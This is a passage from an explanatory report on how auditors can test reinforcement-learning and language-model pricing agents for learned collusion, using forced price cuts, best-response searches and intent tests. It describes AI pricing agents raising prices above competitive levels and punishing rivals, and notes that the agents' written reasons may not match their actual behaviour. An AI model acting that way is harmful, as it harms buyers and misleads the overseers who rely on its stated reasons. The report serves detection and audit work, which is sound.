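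This is a reasonable conclusion about how the policies respond to a threat, but the test gives little evidence about whether they punish others. A frozen policy cannot learn that its new opponent is a grim trigger. A policy that had settled in training at exactly the test's starting prices would pass, because both firms would keep charging them. The 1,577 policies that failed must have had other long-run prices, so most of them probably started the test in an unfamiliar state. A policy with a punishment rule can fail in the same way. For example, if a win-stay lose-shift policy has settled at 1.78 and the test starts at 1.93, it will charge 1.47 in the first period and set off the trigger.

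To test whether the policy punishes, the auditor should have the scripted rival undercut it. The rival starts at the price the policy's training partner charged, so that the policy begins in its usual state. The rival then cuts its price once and restores it, cuts it and keeps it low, or cuts it every second period. These scripts show whether the policy's response lasts as long as the undercutting and whether the policy raises its price again after the rival does.

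### When the auditor holds only one firm's policy

An authority may obtain one firm's policy but not its competitor's. It can still run the scripted tests, because market records show the price the competitor usually charges. If it also has a demand and cost model, it can calculate the best response to the policy and see how well each firm does.

Luo and colleagues call this measure cooperative robustness. They find the reply that earns a rival the most against the frozen policy, then compare the rival's discounted profit with the policy's. If several replies are equally good for the rival, they use the one that leaves the policy worst off. The table applies the measure to the earlier two-price market, where a firm earns 3 if both price high, 1 if both price low, 5.2 if it undercuts and 0 if it is undercut. Play starts as if both firms had just priced high.

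| Policy under test | Rival's best reply | Policy's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | Always low | 0 | 104 |
| One low period after each undercut, then high | Always low | 9.7 | 63.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always high | 60 | 60 |
| Always low | Always low | 20 | 20 |

The second policy punishes too weakly to stop a determined rival from cutting its price. Against tit-for-tat, any rival that has learned how the policy responds does better by keeping its price high. A single policy can therefore deter price cuts, even though sustaining a high price takes two firms.

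Luo and colleagues average the profits over all starting states. Like weighting by basin size, this average can hide a grim trigger, so the auditor should also report the result of starting from current market prices.

Luo and colleagues found that some of the 1,000 policies from 500 Q-learning runs kept high profits even against a best response. They labelled this group, the top third of the sample, "robust", so the label is relative and does not mean that each policy deters every deviation. They also found no credible threats among the trained pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the average policy to be exploitable, but Luo and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume the same of the policy under investigation.

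If the authority later obtains the competitor's policy, it can test the two policies together and compare the results with those against rivals the firm's policy did not train with. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, policies that had trained together could exceed a profit gain of 0.80 with little or no further learning, and the researchers suggest treating such patterns as a sign of earlier coordination. But two algorithms that had adapted to each other in the live market could show the same pattern without contact between the firms.

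### Harm from a convention between two policies

A convention that works only between two particular policies still harms buyers while both are in use. At a price of 1.78, buyers pay about 21 percent more than at the Nash price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that this harm is real. Rematching predicts what would happen if one firm changed its policy, so it cannot replace testing the two policies that are actually setting prices.

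Given these results, prices would probably be low if firms trained their algorithms separately and then froze them, because each algorithm would face rivals it had not trained with. Two algorithms are more likely to be well matched, and so to keep prices high, if they keep learning in the market, if one firm trains against a copy of its competitor's policy, or if a common supplier trains both.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that entry, retraining or a change of competitor would break up such a pair, but they limit this claim to frozen policies. If the algorithms keep learning, the lower prices may not last. If prices changed every minute, a recovery over 40,000 periods would take only four weeks.

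## Testing neural-network and language-model pricing policies

A Q-table gives the auditor a complete list of states and prices, but many newer pricing programs contain no such list. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table and uses trained parameters to calculate a price from inputs such as last period's prices. A language model takes a written description of the market and generates a reply that sets the price. The forced cut still works because an auditor can freeze these policies, put them in a chosen situation and record the price, but the test needs more runs and more care.

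### What the auditor can no longer list

A network that accepts any price as an input has infinitely many states, so the auditor can only test a sample. With two firms and one period of memory, sampling 100 prices per firm gives 10,000 combinations to query. Frick uses such queries to draw a phase diagram, which is like a strategy graph for continuous prices. Its lines show how each pair of prices changes from period to period. The published example has two fixed points, one at a high price and one near the Nash price. Prices returned to the high point after a small one-period deviation but settled near the Nash price after a larger one. An auditor who tried only one size of cut would have seen only one of these outcomes, so the auditor needs to try cuts ranging from very small to very large.

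Many neural policies also choose prices at random. Frick's network produces the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which the firm's price is drawn. If each price has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the runs with and without the cut use separate draws, the auditor needs about 200 pairs of runs to estimate the rival's first reply with a standard error of 0.005. Frick removes this noise in testing by always charging the mean, but the firm may be using the random version. With two fixed points, a few unlucky draws could move prices from the high one to the low one without any forced cut, and a test that uses only mean prices would not show this. The training method can also make it hard to identify a stable policy. The 2025 paper *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes this problem with proximal policy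 optimisation, a common learning method, because it keeps exploring throughout training.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a measure that suits random policies. It compares the prices a policy charges after its rival has kept to the usual price with those it charges after the rival has departed from it. The measure, called total variation distance, adds up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each price and halves the sum. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no price in common. For two firms in an equilibrium that relies on punishment, they prove that the distance must be at least

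(1 − δ) × loss from punishment / (highest one-period profit − lowest one-period profit).

In the standard market, the average punishment from the 2020 experiments, worth about 0.24, gives a minimum distance of 0.05 × 0.24 / 0.335, or about 0.04. Two samples of 1,000 prices from the same uniform distribution over 15 prices would differ by about 0.07 by chance, so the auditor may need many thousands of draws. A positive distance shows only that the policy responds to its rival. It would also be positive for a firm that always charges its static best response, or for one that raised its price after its rival cut its own.

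When histories are long, an auditor cannot test an agent on every possible one. The language-model agents in Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) read up to 100 periods of prices, sales and profits, as well as notes they wrote in the previous period. With two firms and 15 possible prices, there would be 15²⁰⁰ possible price histories over 100 periods. The auditor can instead start from histories that occurred in the market and change one price at a time, but the sales and profits in the edited history must match the new price. Removing a number from the prompt may not hide it from the agent. Arslan and colleagues removed the rival's price from some of their prompts, but each agent could still work it out exactly from its own sales.

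An agent's notes are memory that the list of past prices doesn't include, and some neural networks also carry internal values from one period to the next. The auditor has to save this memory just before the cut and restore it for every run, so that no run starts with traces of an earlier one. Even after prices recover, the memory may still differ from its state before the cut. Forcing the same cut again in the same run can reveal this. A Q-table with one period of memory would respond the same way again, whereas an agent with notes might respond more harshly or not at all.

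### Adapting the forced cut

1. Freeze the network or language model and save everything it carries from one period to the next.
2. Let the policies settle from several starting histories, including recent ones from the market.
3. Run the simulation with and without the cut from the same saved memory, using the same random draws where possible, and repeat this many times.
4. Vary the size and length of the cut, and test each firm as the deviator.
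5. Report how often the cut lost money and how widely the results varied, as well as the average.
6. Train a new algorithm to earn as much as possible against the frozen policy.

In the last step, a new algorithm searches for a profitable deviation, which replaces the exact best-response calculation that is possible with tables. The best possible deviation would earn at least as much extra profit as the one the algorithm finds. If the algorithm finds no profitable deviation, there may be none, or it may have missed one. The search is still necessary because, in most of the Q-table pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, a single price cut was unprofitable but other deviations were profitable.

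An auditor can test how well the new algorithm searches by first training it against frozen Q-tables, for which the largest possible gain can be computed exactly. If the algorithm finds only half of that gain, its failure to exploit a neural network is weak evidence of deterrence. With random policies, the auditor should also choose the best plan in one set of simulations and measure its profit in another. Otherwise, part of the chosen plan's measured profit may come from lucky draws, and the result would not be a reliable lower bound.

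### Soft actor-critic algorithms

Frick uses average-reward soft actor-critic, which trains two kinds of neural network together. The critic estimates the value of each price in each state, and the actor learns to choose the prices with the highest estimated values, while a constraint keeps its choices partly random. Each update also changes the estimates for similar prices, so training takes about 50,000 periods instead of the roughly one million for Q-learning, but 50,000 periods is still almost six years at one price change an hour.

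The average profit gain over 100 runs was about 0.30, compared with about 0.40 for firms that price uniformly at random. Frick forced one firm to charge its static best response for one period and tracked its profit for 100 periods. The gains in the table are percentage changes in that profit, averaged over the 100 periods.

| Training periods | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Cuts that did not pay |
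|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.0042% | 0.0012% | 0.0083% | 41% |
| 30,000 | −0.0003% | 0.0071% | 0.044% | 29% |
| 50,000 | −0.0017% | 0.0029% | 0.017% | 36% |

After 50,000 periods, the price cut was still profitable in almost two thirds of the tests. Frick points out that the gains were typically only hundredths of a percent, but this doesn't mean that punishment had nearly deterred price cuts. A profit gain of 0.30 corresponds to both firms charging about 1.56. If one firm cut its price to 1.51 and the rival never responded, the first firm's profit would rise by about 0.9 percent for one period. Averaged over 100 periods, this is about 0.01 percent, roughly the size of the gains in the table. The gains are small because undercutting a price that low adds little profit, and because the measure spreads one period's gain over 100.

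The share of unprofitable cuts can also be misleading. It was highest after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. At such prices, the static best response is almost the price the firm already charges, so a tiny change in later prices can determine whether the cut is profitable. Frick's results are better evidence of deterrence where prices were high and the cut would have been profitable against a rival that didn't respond.

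When the price cut was unprofitable, the average response was one period of punishment followed by a gradual return to higher prices. The policies took only last period's prices as input, so they could not track how long a punishment had lasted. The two firms first matched each other's low price, and then each responded to the matched price with a slightly higher one. In about half of all runs, prices rose and fell in a two-period cycle after the deviation, and the swings shrank as prices returned to the fixed point.

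The price cut did not pay in 36 percent of the simulations. In about 20 percent of the simulations where it did pay, or roughly 13 percent of all simulations, the rival punished the cut too mildly to deter it. These figures suggest that a price war followed the cut in about half of the simulations but deterred it in only about a third.

When Frick repeated the same forced price for five periods, 17 percent of the previously unprofitable deviations became profitable, though again by only hundredths of a percent. The result also depends on the discount factor, which is the weight given to later profits. Soft actor-critic maximises average profit without a discount factor, so the auditor has to choose one. A lower discount factor makes more cuts look profitable, so the auditor should report results for a range of plausible values.

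Proximal policy optimisation produced the highest prices, much higher than those in the soft actor-critic runs. Frick reports that it reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, but its policies charged high prices whatever the rival did, so they would not punish a forced price cut.

### Deep Q-networks

In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2023) trained 100 pairs of deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the values that a Q-table would store. The demand formula is the standard one, but the network observes only a summary of recent prices: each firm's price level and the direction and duration of the rival's latest price movement. It chooses one of six moves relative to the rival's current price, from a large cut to a three-step increase. The average price is 1.646, a price index of 0.38, in the paper's May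 2026 version.

Banerjee forced the rival to raise or lower its price by two or three grid steps and hold it there for five periods. The network's price followed the rival's in both directions, which Banerjee interprets as punishing cuts and accommodating increases. But a firm that maximised only its current profit would also follow the rival in both directions. The last column of the table below shows how much that firm's price, the static best response, would change if the rival started at 1.646.

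| Change in the rival's price | Network's response | Change in static best response |
|---|---|---|
| +0.157 | +0.099 | +0.067 |
| +0.236 | +0.066 | +0.098 |
| −0.157 | −0.057 | −0.068 |
| −0.236 | −0.074 | −0.101 |

After both cuts, the network lowered its price by less than the static best response fell. The available moves also encourage this pattern, because each is relative to the rival's price. A network that always matched its rival's price would follow it up and down without having learned anything about punishment. The auditor therefore needs to run the same test on untrained networks with the same six moves.

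Banerjee's profit test provides better evidence. After a history of high prices, one firm made a three-step cut while its rival held the high price. Both policies then set prices freely. Across 800 such cuts, the deviating firm gained an average of 0.042 in the first period and lost 0.288 afterwards, a net loss of 0.246. A cut from a high price can reduce profit even without punishment, because it can bring the rival's price down sooner. If both firms always charged the static best response to each other's last price, a cut from 1.79 to 1.55 would lose about 0.03. That is only about a tenth of the loss Banerjee found, so ordinary best responses cannot explain most of it.

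A pair might not settle at the high starting prices, so the test does not directly show that punishment protects the pair's long-run price. The auditor should repeat the test from each pair's long-run prices and check whether prices recover. If they don't, the loss may come from the pair settling at a lower price.

Banerjee also retrained the networks in a market where a firm that made a large enough price cut received half of all demand at a fixed price for five periods, which partly protected it from retaliation. Average prices fell to 1.565, closing 47 percent of the gap to the Nash price, as one would expect if the threat of punishment had kept them high. But the protection also raised the firm's profit in the period of the cut by 0.111, which made undercutting more attractive even against a rival that would never punish.

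In some markets, the response also depends on when the cut occurs. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) studies firms that sell a limited stock over a fixed number of periods. After a deviation, prices fell, and then both firms quickly returned to collusion. The policies punished a rival's cut by undercutting slightly in the middle of the selling season, and punished more strongly near the end. Because a cut in the last period cannot be punished, the auditor should force cuts at several dates and stock levels.

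### Looking inside a neural policy

The simplest way to examine a network is to change one input and see how the price changes. An auditor can test every input to Banerjee's networks, because the summary of past prices has only 375 possible states and the network estimates six values for each. The whole policy therefore fits in a table of 2,250 numbers. Banerjee compared the two training markets using the values for states in which prices were high and steady. A price cut had the highest estimated value in 18.4 percent of these cases after ordinary training and in 46.9 percent after training with protected undercutting.

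Arslan and colleagues tested whether hiding the rival's past prices from frozen policies would shrink their response to a forced price cut. They measured this response after subtracting ordinary best responses. The estimated change was −0.70 on their scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −10.75 to +10.75, so the test could not show whether the information mattered. Hiding an input can also create conditions that were absent from the policy's training. Replacing the rival's price with another realistic price avoids this problem.

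Switching off part of a policy can show which component sets the price. Arslan and colleagues trained agents that combined a small language model with a Q-table. In one version of the experiment, keeping the same partner raised profits by 0.206 of the gap between the Nash and monopoly levels. When the researchers switched off the language model's influence on prices, the increase was 0.204. The Q-table therefore produced nearly all of the effect, and an auditor who examined only the language model would have missed this.

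These methods identify which inputs and components affect the price, but they do not trace the response to particular activations, the intermediate values inside the network. To do that, an auditor would have to find activations that change after a rival's price cut, alter them directly, and check whether the policy stops lowering its price. A clear result would explain only how the network produces the response, so the auditor would still need the profit calculation to determine whether the response deters a cut.

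### Language-model agents and their rivals' past prices

Garra describes and partly repeats an experiment from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer. In the original experiment, pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market based on the standard one, without seeing the demand formula. The experiment used two prompts, both with instructions to seek the highest long-run profit. The first, here called the profitability prompt, included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the second, the undercutting prompt, included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices exceeded the Nash level under both prompts and were higher under the profitability prompt.

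To look for rewards and punishments, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on the previous period:

own price = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price + error.

A positive b means that the agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less. A positive a means that the agent's prices change gradually. If the rival permanently lowers its price by one unit, the agent's price eventually falls by b / (1 − a). Garra estimated the same equation for DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using 2,100 observations for each prompt.

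| Agent and prompt | a | b | Long-run response, b / (1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profitability | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4, undercutting | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profitability | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting | 0.829 | 0.165 | 0.96 |

Fish and colleagues regard the positive values of b as consistent with reward and punishment. Those values are also consistent with ordinary competition, since a static best responder in this market would have a b of about 0.4. The GPT-4 agents responded less strongly than that even in the long run. The DeepSeek agents eventually followed their rivals almost one for one, but this estimate is imprecise because a is close to 1. If a were 0.95 instead of 0.919, the long-run response under the profitability prompt would be about 1.5.

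Garra's results also don't show that stronger responses go with higher prices. The DeepSeek agents responded more strongly in the short run under the undercutting prompt than under the profitability prompt, but only 29 percent of their runs ended above the Nash price, compared with 76 percent under the profitability prompt. Garra warns that prices may have settled before the observations began, so the equation may mostly describe prices that hardly changed. Such data contain little information about how an agent would respond to a deep cut.

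A forced cut would provide that information. The auditor would restore an earlier point in a run, lower one agent's price, recalculate the sales and profits at the new price, and let both agents continue. The auditor must use the same model and prompt as the firm, because results can differ greatly between models. In experiments by Arslan and colleagues, keeping the same partner raised the profits of two Qwen2.5 models when the prompt left out the rival's price. With the same prompt, a Mistral model earned nearly the monopoly profit whether or not it kept its partner.

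### Checking what an agent writes against what it does

Fish and colleagues also searched the agents' written plans for mentions of price wars. Most of the sentences they found treated a price war as something to avoid, and these sentences were more common under the profitability prompt. To test whether such reasoning affected prices, they restarted completed runs from an earlier point, with an agent's plans replaced by text expressing concern about a price war. Prices were significantly higher than in the original runs.

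This shows that the text can influence prices, but not that either agent would punish a price cut. An agent may keep its price high because it expects retaliation that its rival would never carry out. To test whether an agent would retaliate, the auditor has to force the other to cut its price and observe the response. Separate runs with neutral text of the same length would also help, since replacing an agent's plans might change its price whatever the new text said.

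Garra found 1,610 sentences about price wars in the plans of the DeepSeek agents but did not repeat the text-replacement experiment because of its cost. Agents given the profitability prompt wrote 73.5 percent of the sentences that treated a price war as something to avoid, while those given the undercutting prompt wrote 69.7 percent of the sentences that discussed starting or escalating one. Prices were lowest under the undercutting prompt, so an auditor who took talk of starting or escalating price wars as a sign of collusion would suspect the agents that were competing harder.

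Something can also affect an agent's prices without appearing in its text. In one of Garra's experiments, a simulated regulator reduced the agents' profits when they kept prices above the Nash level. The agents saw the lower profits but not the rule behind them. Under the profitability prompt, the price index was 0.57 without the regulator and 0.08 with it, though there were only seven runs of each. Garra searched the plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear evidence that the agents had recognised the regulator.

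The auditor can test an agent's stated reason by changing the circumstances it refers to. If an agent writes that it keeps its price high to avoid retaliation, the auditor can pair it with a scripted rival that never retaliates and let it see several cuts go unpunished. If the agent acts on its stated reason, it should then become more willing to undercut. If an agent writes that it will match any cut, the auditor can force cuts of several sizes and check whether the agent matches each one. The auditor should also run these tests on agents that never mention price wars, because an agent can punish a rival without writing about it.

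## What the tests can show about intent

The price path from a test does not by itself show that an algorithm punishes its rivals or that a firm has colluded. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the other.

### Six claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The policy lowers its price after a rival's cut | The forced cut |
| The response makes that cut unprofitable | The deviating firm's discounted profit with and without the cut |
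| No deviation pays | The best-response calculation against the frozen policy |
| The policy responds this way to any rival | Undercutting by scripted rivals and by policies from other training runs |
| The algorithm learned the response because punishment deters | Retraining under changed conditions, and records from training |
| The firm wanted this | Documents, design choices, and what the firm did with its own test results |

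A claim in the table can be true even if the claims above it are false. For example, a firm that writes a rule by hand to punish price cuts wants the punishment, even though no algorithm learned it.

The evidence is also much stronger for some claims about punishment than for others. In nearly all the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, the rival's price fell after the cut and the cut was unprofitable, but there was only one pair in which neither firm had a profitable deviation. An auditor who reports that an algorithm "punishes" should therefore say which of these results they mean.

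### Three standards for calling high prices collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if the algorithms have learned collusive strategies. It is spurious if they reach high prices in a market where collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium, for example because the algorithms have no memory or give no weight to future profit. In the standard market, where collusive equilibria exist, an auditor has to examine the strategies to decide which kind is present. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the 2023 paper classifies the collusion in the 2020 experiments as genuine because of how the algorithms responded to forced price cuts and because profits depended on the discount factor.

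How an algorithm explores can determine which kind of collusion results. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) argues that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, and contrasts them with algorithms that explore mechanically. An algorithm explores mechanically if, for example, all its initial profit estimates are higher than any price could earn. It charges the price with the highest estimate, lowers that estimate when the profit falls short, and moves on to another price. It may try an undercut only while its rival's price is low, and never try it again.

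Den Boer and colleagues apply a stricter standard. They count a pair of strategies as collusive only if both contain a punishment and each is a best response to the other. Before accepting that an algorithm threatens competition, they also want evidence from a realistic setting, in which demand is random and unknown to the firms, the firms start their algorithms at different times, and researchers measure the gain by each firm's actual objective. The algorithm should also perform well against reasonable competitive algorithms.

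Q-learning failed this last requirement in simulations by den Boer and colleagues. They paired it with Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses a price more often the more profit that price seems to have earned. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a firm facing a Q-learning rival scored 0.62 on the profit scale if it used Exp3 and 0.49 if it used Q-learning. The Q-learning rival's own score fell from 0.49 to 0.26 when it faced Exp3. They conclude that a rational firm would be unlikely to choose Q-learning unless it knew that its competitor would use it too. These scores include play from the first period of learning, so they are little evidence of how a firm that trains its policy offline would do. The requirements also concern whether firms would adopt such algorithms without coordinating. An auditor can show that two policies already in use deter price cuts even if the policies don't meet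 all the requirements.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, whose paper is due at a conference in November 2026, argue that profitable deviations are missing because they were never tried, rather than because the threat of punishment deters them. They suggest that pairs of trained policies resemble a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens in normal play and wrong only about situations that never arise.

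They also offer evidence from finer price grids, which spread the same amount of exploration over more states. With training fixed at two million periods, the average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The results for the two finest grids may be poor evidence of learned behaviour. With 100 prices, a table has a million cells, so each cell receives two updates on average. The best price against a rival that prices at random has an index of about 0.23, and the starting values used in 2020 already favour that price. The final prices were nearly identical across all the pairs, as one would expect if training had barely changed the tables.

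Requiring that no deviation be profitable seems too strict for an audit. A human cartel member doesn't know exactly how its partners would react either, and it might overlook a profitable deviation. Deterrence depends on the deviations a firm could realistically find, so an auditor should report separately any gain that requires knowing the rival's exact policy.

### Whether the algorithm learned to punish because punishment deters

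The retraining experiments come closest to testing this claim. When the algorithms had no memory, prices fell almost to the competitive level. This suggests that the ability to respond to past prices helped keep prices high, but not that either algorithm lowers its price to deter its rival.

The Q-learning formula gives a reason to doubt that the algorithm punishes price cuts in order to deter future ones. Suppose a rival has cut its price from 1.78 to 1.62. The algorithm can learn that replying with a low price gets the rival to raise its price again sooner, if the rival's current policy works that way. But it cannot learn that punishing now will make the rival less likely to cut in future. That benefit would come from changes in the rival's Q-table, perhaps thousands of periods later, and the formula does not count it toward the value of the low price. Once prices have settled, the rival's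 cuts during training also come from random exploration, which punishment cannot discourage.

Short-run profit may be enough to explain why the other firm lowers its price after the forced cut. In the average response from the 2020 experiments, the firm that cut its price charges 1.56 in the next period, and the other firm charges 1.54. The other firm earns 0.259 at that price, but would earn only 0.204 if it stayed at 1.78. The most it could earn against a price of 1.56 is about 0.260, so the supposed punishment is close to its most profitable price for that period.

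Short-run profit does not explain why both firms charged 1.78 before the cut, but deterrence may still be part of the reason. If one policy had kept its price high after being undercut, the other algorithm would probably have learned to undercut it, and the high price would not have lasted. The high-price pairs that remain after training would therefore mainly be those in which a cut leads to low prices. The low-price response would persist because it deters undercutting, although neither algorithm adopted it for that purpose.

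### A formal definition of intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention for machine learning systems. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

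This version of the definition depends on what the system believes and values, which an auditor usually cannot observe. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the auditor fixes the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would find the best policy after any such intervention and switches policies only when the new one is strictly better for it.

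An experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level, illustrates the behavioural definition of intent. One trained agent kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not by itself the reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin was moved, which by this definition shows that it intended to get the coin.

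A frozen pricing policy cannot change its behaviour, so an auditor would have to apply the definition to the training program. For example, to find out whether the algorithm charges 1.54 after a cut in order to bring its rival back to 1.78, the auditor could take these steps:

1. Write a rival that follows the original rival's policy but, after a cut, returns to 1.78 on the usual schedule whatever the algorithm charges.
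2. Retrain the algorithm many times against this rival, and many times against the original rival's policy.
3. Compare how the two groups of policies respond to a cut. Comparing single policies would not be enough, because two training runs differ even under the same conditions.

If the low price disappears only when the rival's return is guaranteed, the definition implies that the algorithm charged it to bring the rival back. Given the average figures above, the low price would probably remain even with that guarantee, because a price of 1.54 earns more than 1.78 in that period.

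The auditor could also ask why the algorithm charges 1.78, by retraining it against a rival that charges 1.78 in every period. Nearly any learning algorithm would then move to 1.62, the most profitable reply. By the behavioural definition, it had kept its own price high in order to keep its rival's price high. But an algorithm without memory would also switch to 1.62, even though its policy cannot respond to a rival. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition may attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, and that it suits systems better the more closely they resemble rational agents. The large best-response gains suggest that trained Q-tables are often far from rational.

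With language models, fixing the outcome can change other things too. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a pricing agent that its rival will never retaliate could have similar side effects.

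### High prices without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how algorithms that have no memory and ignore future profit can still keep prices high. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. Each algorithm's profit depends on both prices, so the two algorithms' estimates become correlated, and the algorithms tend to raise and lower their prices together.

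The earlier two-price market illustrates this (3 each if both price high, 1 each if both price low, 5.2 and 0 if one undercuts). Each algorithm keeps only two estimates, one for each price, charges the price with the higher estimate, and updates only that estimate, with a learning rate of 0.15. Suppose a few profitable experiments have raised firm 1's estimate for the low price to 3.10:

| Period | Firm 1's estimates (high, low) | Firm 2's estimates (high, low) | Prices charged (firm 1, firm 2) |
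|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.10 | 3.00, 2.90 | Low, high |
| 2 | 3.00, 3.42 | 2.55, 2.90 | Low, low |
| 3 | 3.00, 3.05 | 2.55, 2.62 | Low, low |
| 4 | 3.00, 2.74 | 2.55, 2.37 | High, high |

The undercut lowers firm 2's estimate for the high price, so firm 2 switches to the low price. While both firms charge the low price, their estimates for it fall, but their estimates for the high price don't change because neither firm is charging it. After two periods, both firms' estimates are again higher for the high price than for the low price.

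Firm 1 earns a discounted total of 7.05 over the first three periods, compared with 8.56 if both firms had kept prices high. An observer would see an undercut, a price war that made it unprofitable, and a return to high prices, even though neither algorithm has any memory of its rival's actions. Freezing the policies distinguishes this pattern from a reward-punishment strategy, because with learning switched off neither firm would respond to a forced cut.

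The high price survives in this example because the algorithms learn nothing about the price they are not charging. *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) calls this asynchronous learning. Under synchronous learning, an algorithm also calculates what the other prices would have earned. The paper finds that, for algorithms that ignore future profit, asynchronous learning can lead to prices close to the monopoly level, while perfect synchronous learning leads to competitive prices. In the table's example, synchronous learning would have lowered the estimates for the high price during the price war, and both firms would have kept charging the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza likewise prove that the coupling disappears if an algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed.

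*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices that look like a failure to learn can also be an equilibrium in which neither algorithm explicitly encodes a threat. One firm uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much on average as the best single price would have. The other firm draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never responds to its rival.

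For example, suppose a learning firm and a rival compete for one sale each period, which goes to the cheaper firm. Costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The rival charges 1 in 37 percent of periods and otherwise charges between 0.37 and 1. It can choose these lower prices so that the learning firm earns almost the same from any price in that range, but slightly more from a price just under 1. The learning firm therefore settles just under 1 and makes a sale only when the rival charges 1. Each firm earns about 0.37 per period, and buyers pay 0.74 (2/e) on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same share of the monopoly price numerically, but their proofs guarantee a smaller share.

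Freezing the learning firm's policy would mislead an auditor here. The frozen policy would always charge just under 1, so the best-response calculation would find that the other firm could earn nearly 1 by undercutting it slightly in every period. This plan would fail against the live algorithm, which would lower its price as it lost sales. That response comes from ordinary learning rather than a rule for punishing rivals, although one could call it a kind of deterrent. To detect such cases, the auditor should repeat the search for profitable deviations with learning switched on.

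### Innocent reasons for a punishing response

A pricing policy can deter price cuts even if the firm adopted it for an ordinary commercial reason. Suppose a shop charges 1.78 but promises to match any lower price that its competitor charged in the previous period. If the auditor forces the competitor to charge 1.62 for one period, the competitor gains 0.032. In the next period, the competitor returns to 1.78 while the shop charges 1.62, which costs the competitor 0.083 after discounting. The cut loses money overall and prices recover, as in the 2020 experiments. Economists have long pointed out that price matching can weaken competition, so the rule can do harm even if the firm's motive was innocent.

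A firm may also use a rival's price to infer market conditions. A petrol station, for example, may take a competitor's price cut as a sign that wholesale prices have fallen or that demand is weak. If the policy observes costs and sales directly, the auditor can hold them constant during the forced cut and check whether the policy still responds. If it observes only prices, the test cannot distinguish punishment from a response to inferred market conditions.

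The auditor can compare the policy with the firm's stated explanation. A price-matching policy should match a small cut exactly and raise its price again as soon as the competitor does. If the policy charges 1.54 whether the competitor cuts to 1.74 or 1.62, price matching does not explain its behaviour.

### What the firm wanted

Testing a pricing policy cannot show why a firm used it. Den Boer and colleagues object to calling algorithmic collusion "autonomous", because algorithms "are simply doing what they are programmed to do". They note that a well-meaning programmer and one who wanted collusive prices could have written the same Q-learning program. Evidence of intent must therefore come from how the firm designed, trained and used the algorithm.

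The range of prices that the algorithm may choose from may be evidence of intent. In the standard market, most of the available prices lie above the Nash price, so even firms that price at random earn more than the Nash profit of 0.223. With prices spaced evenly around the Nash price, they would each earn only 0.172. Den Boer and colleagues see no obvious reason for both firms to choose a range mostly above the Nash price unless they already know the demand or want prices above the competitive level. However, a firm might innocently use the range of prices it has charged in the past.

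Whether the firm trained the algorithm in the market or beforehand in simulation also bears on intent. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 percent of total discounted profits. Learning to collude takes far longer than that, so a firm is unlikely to have started an untrained algorithm in the market for the sake of collusive profits. It could well have trained a policy in simulation for that reason, especially against a copy of its competitor's algorithm.

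A firm's reaction to test results may be the clearest evidence of its intent. After a forced-cut test, the firm can no longer claim not to know how its policy responds to a price cut. If it keeps the policy because the test showed that undercutting would be unprofitable, it has knowingly chosen the punishment. A language model's written reasons are weaker evidence, since they may not match its own behaviour, let alone the firm's aims.

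### Harrington's proposal to prohibit pricing rules

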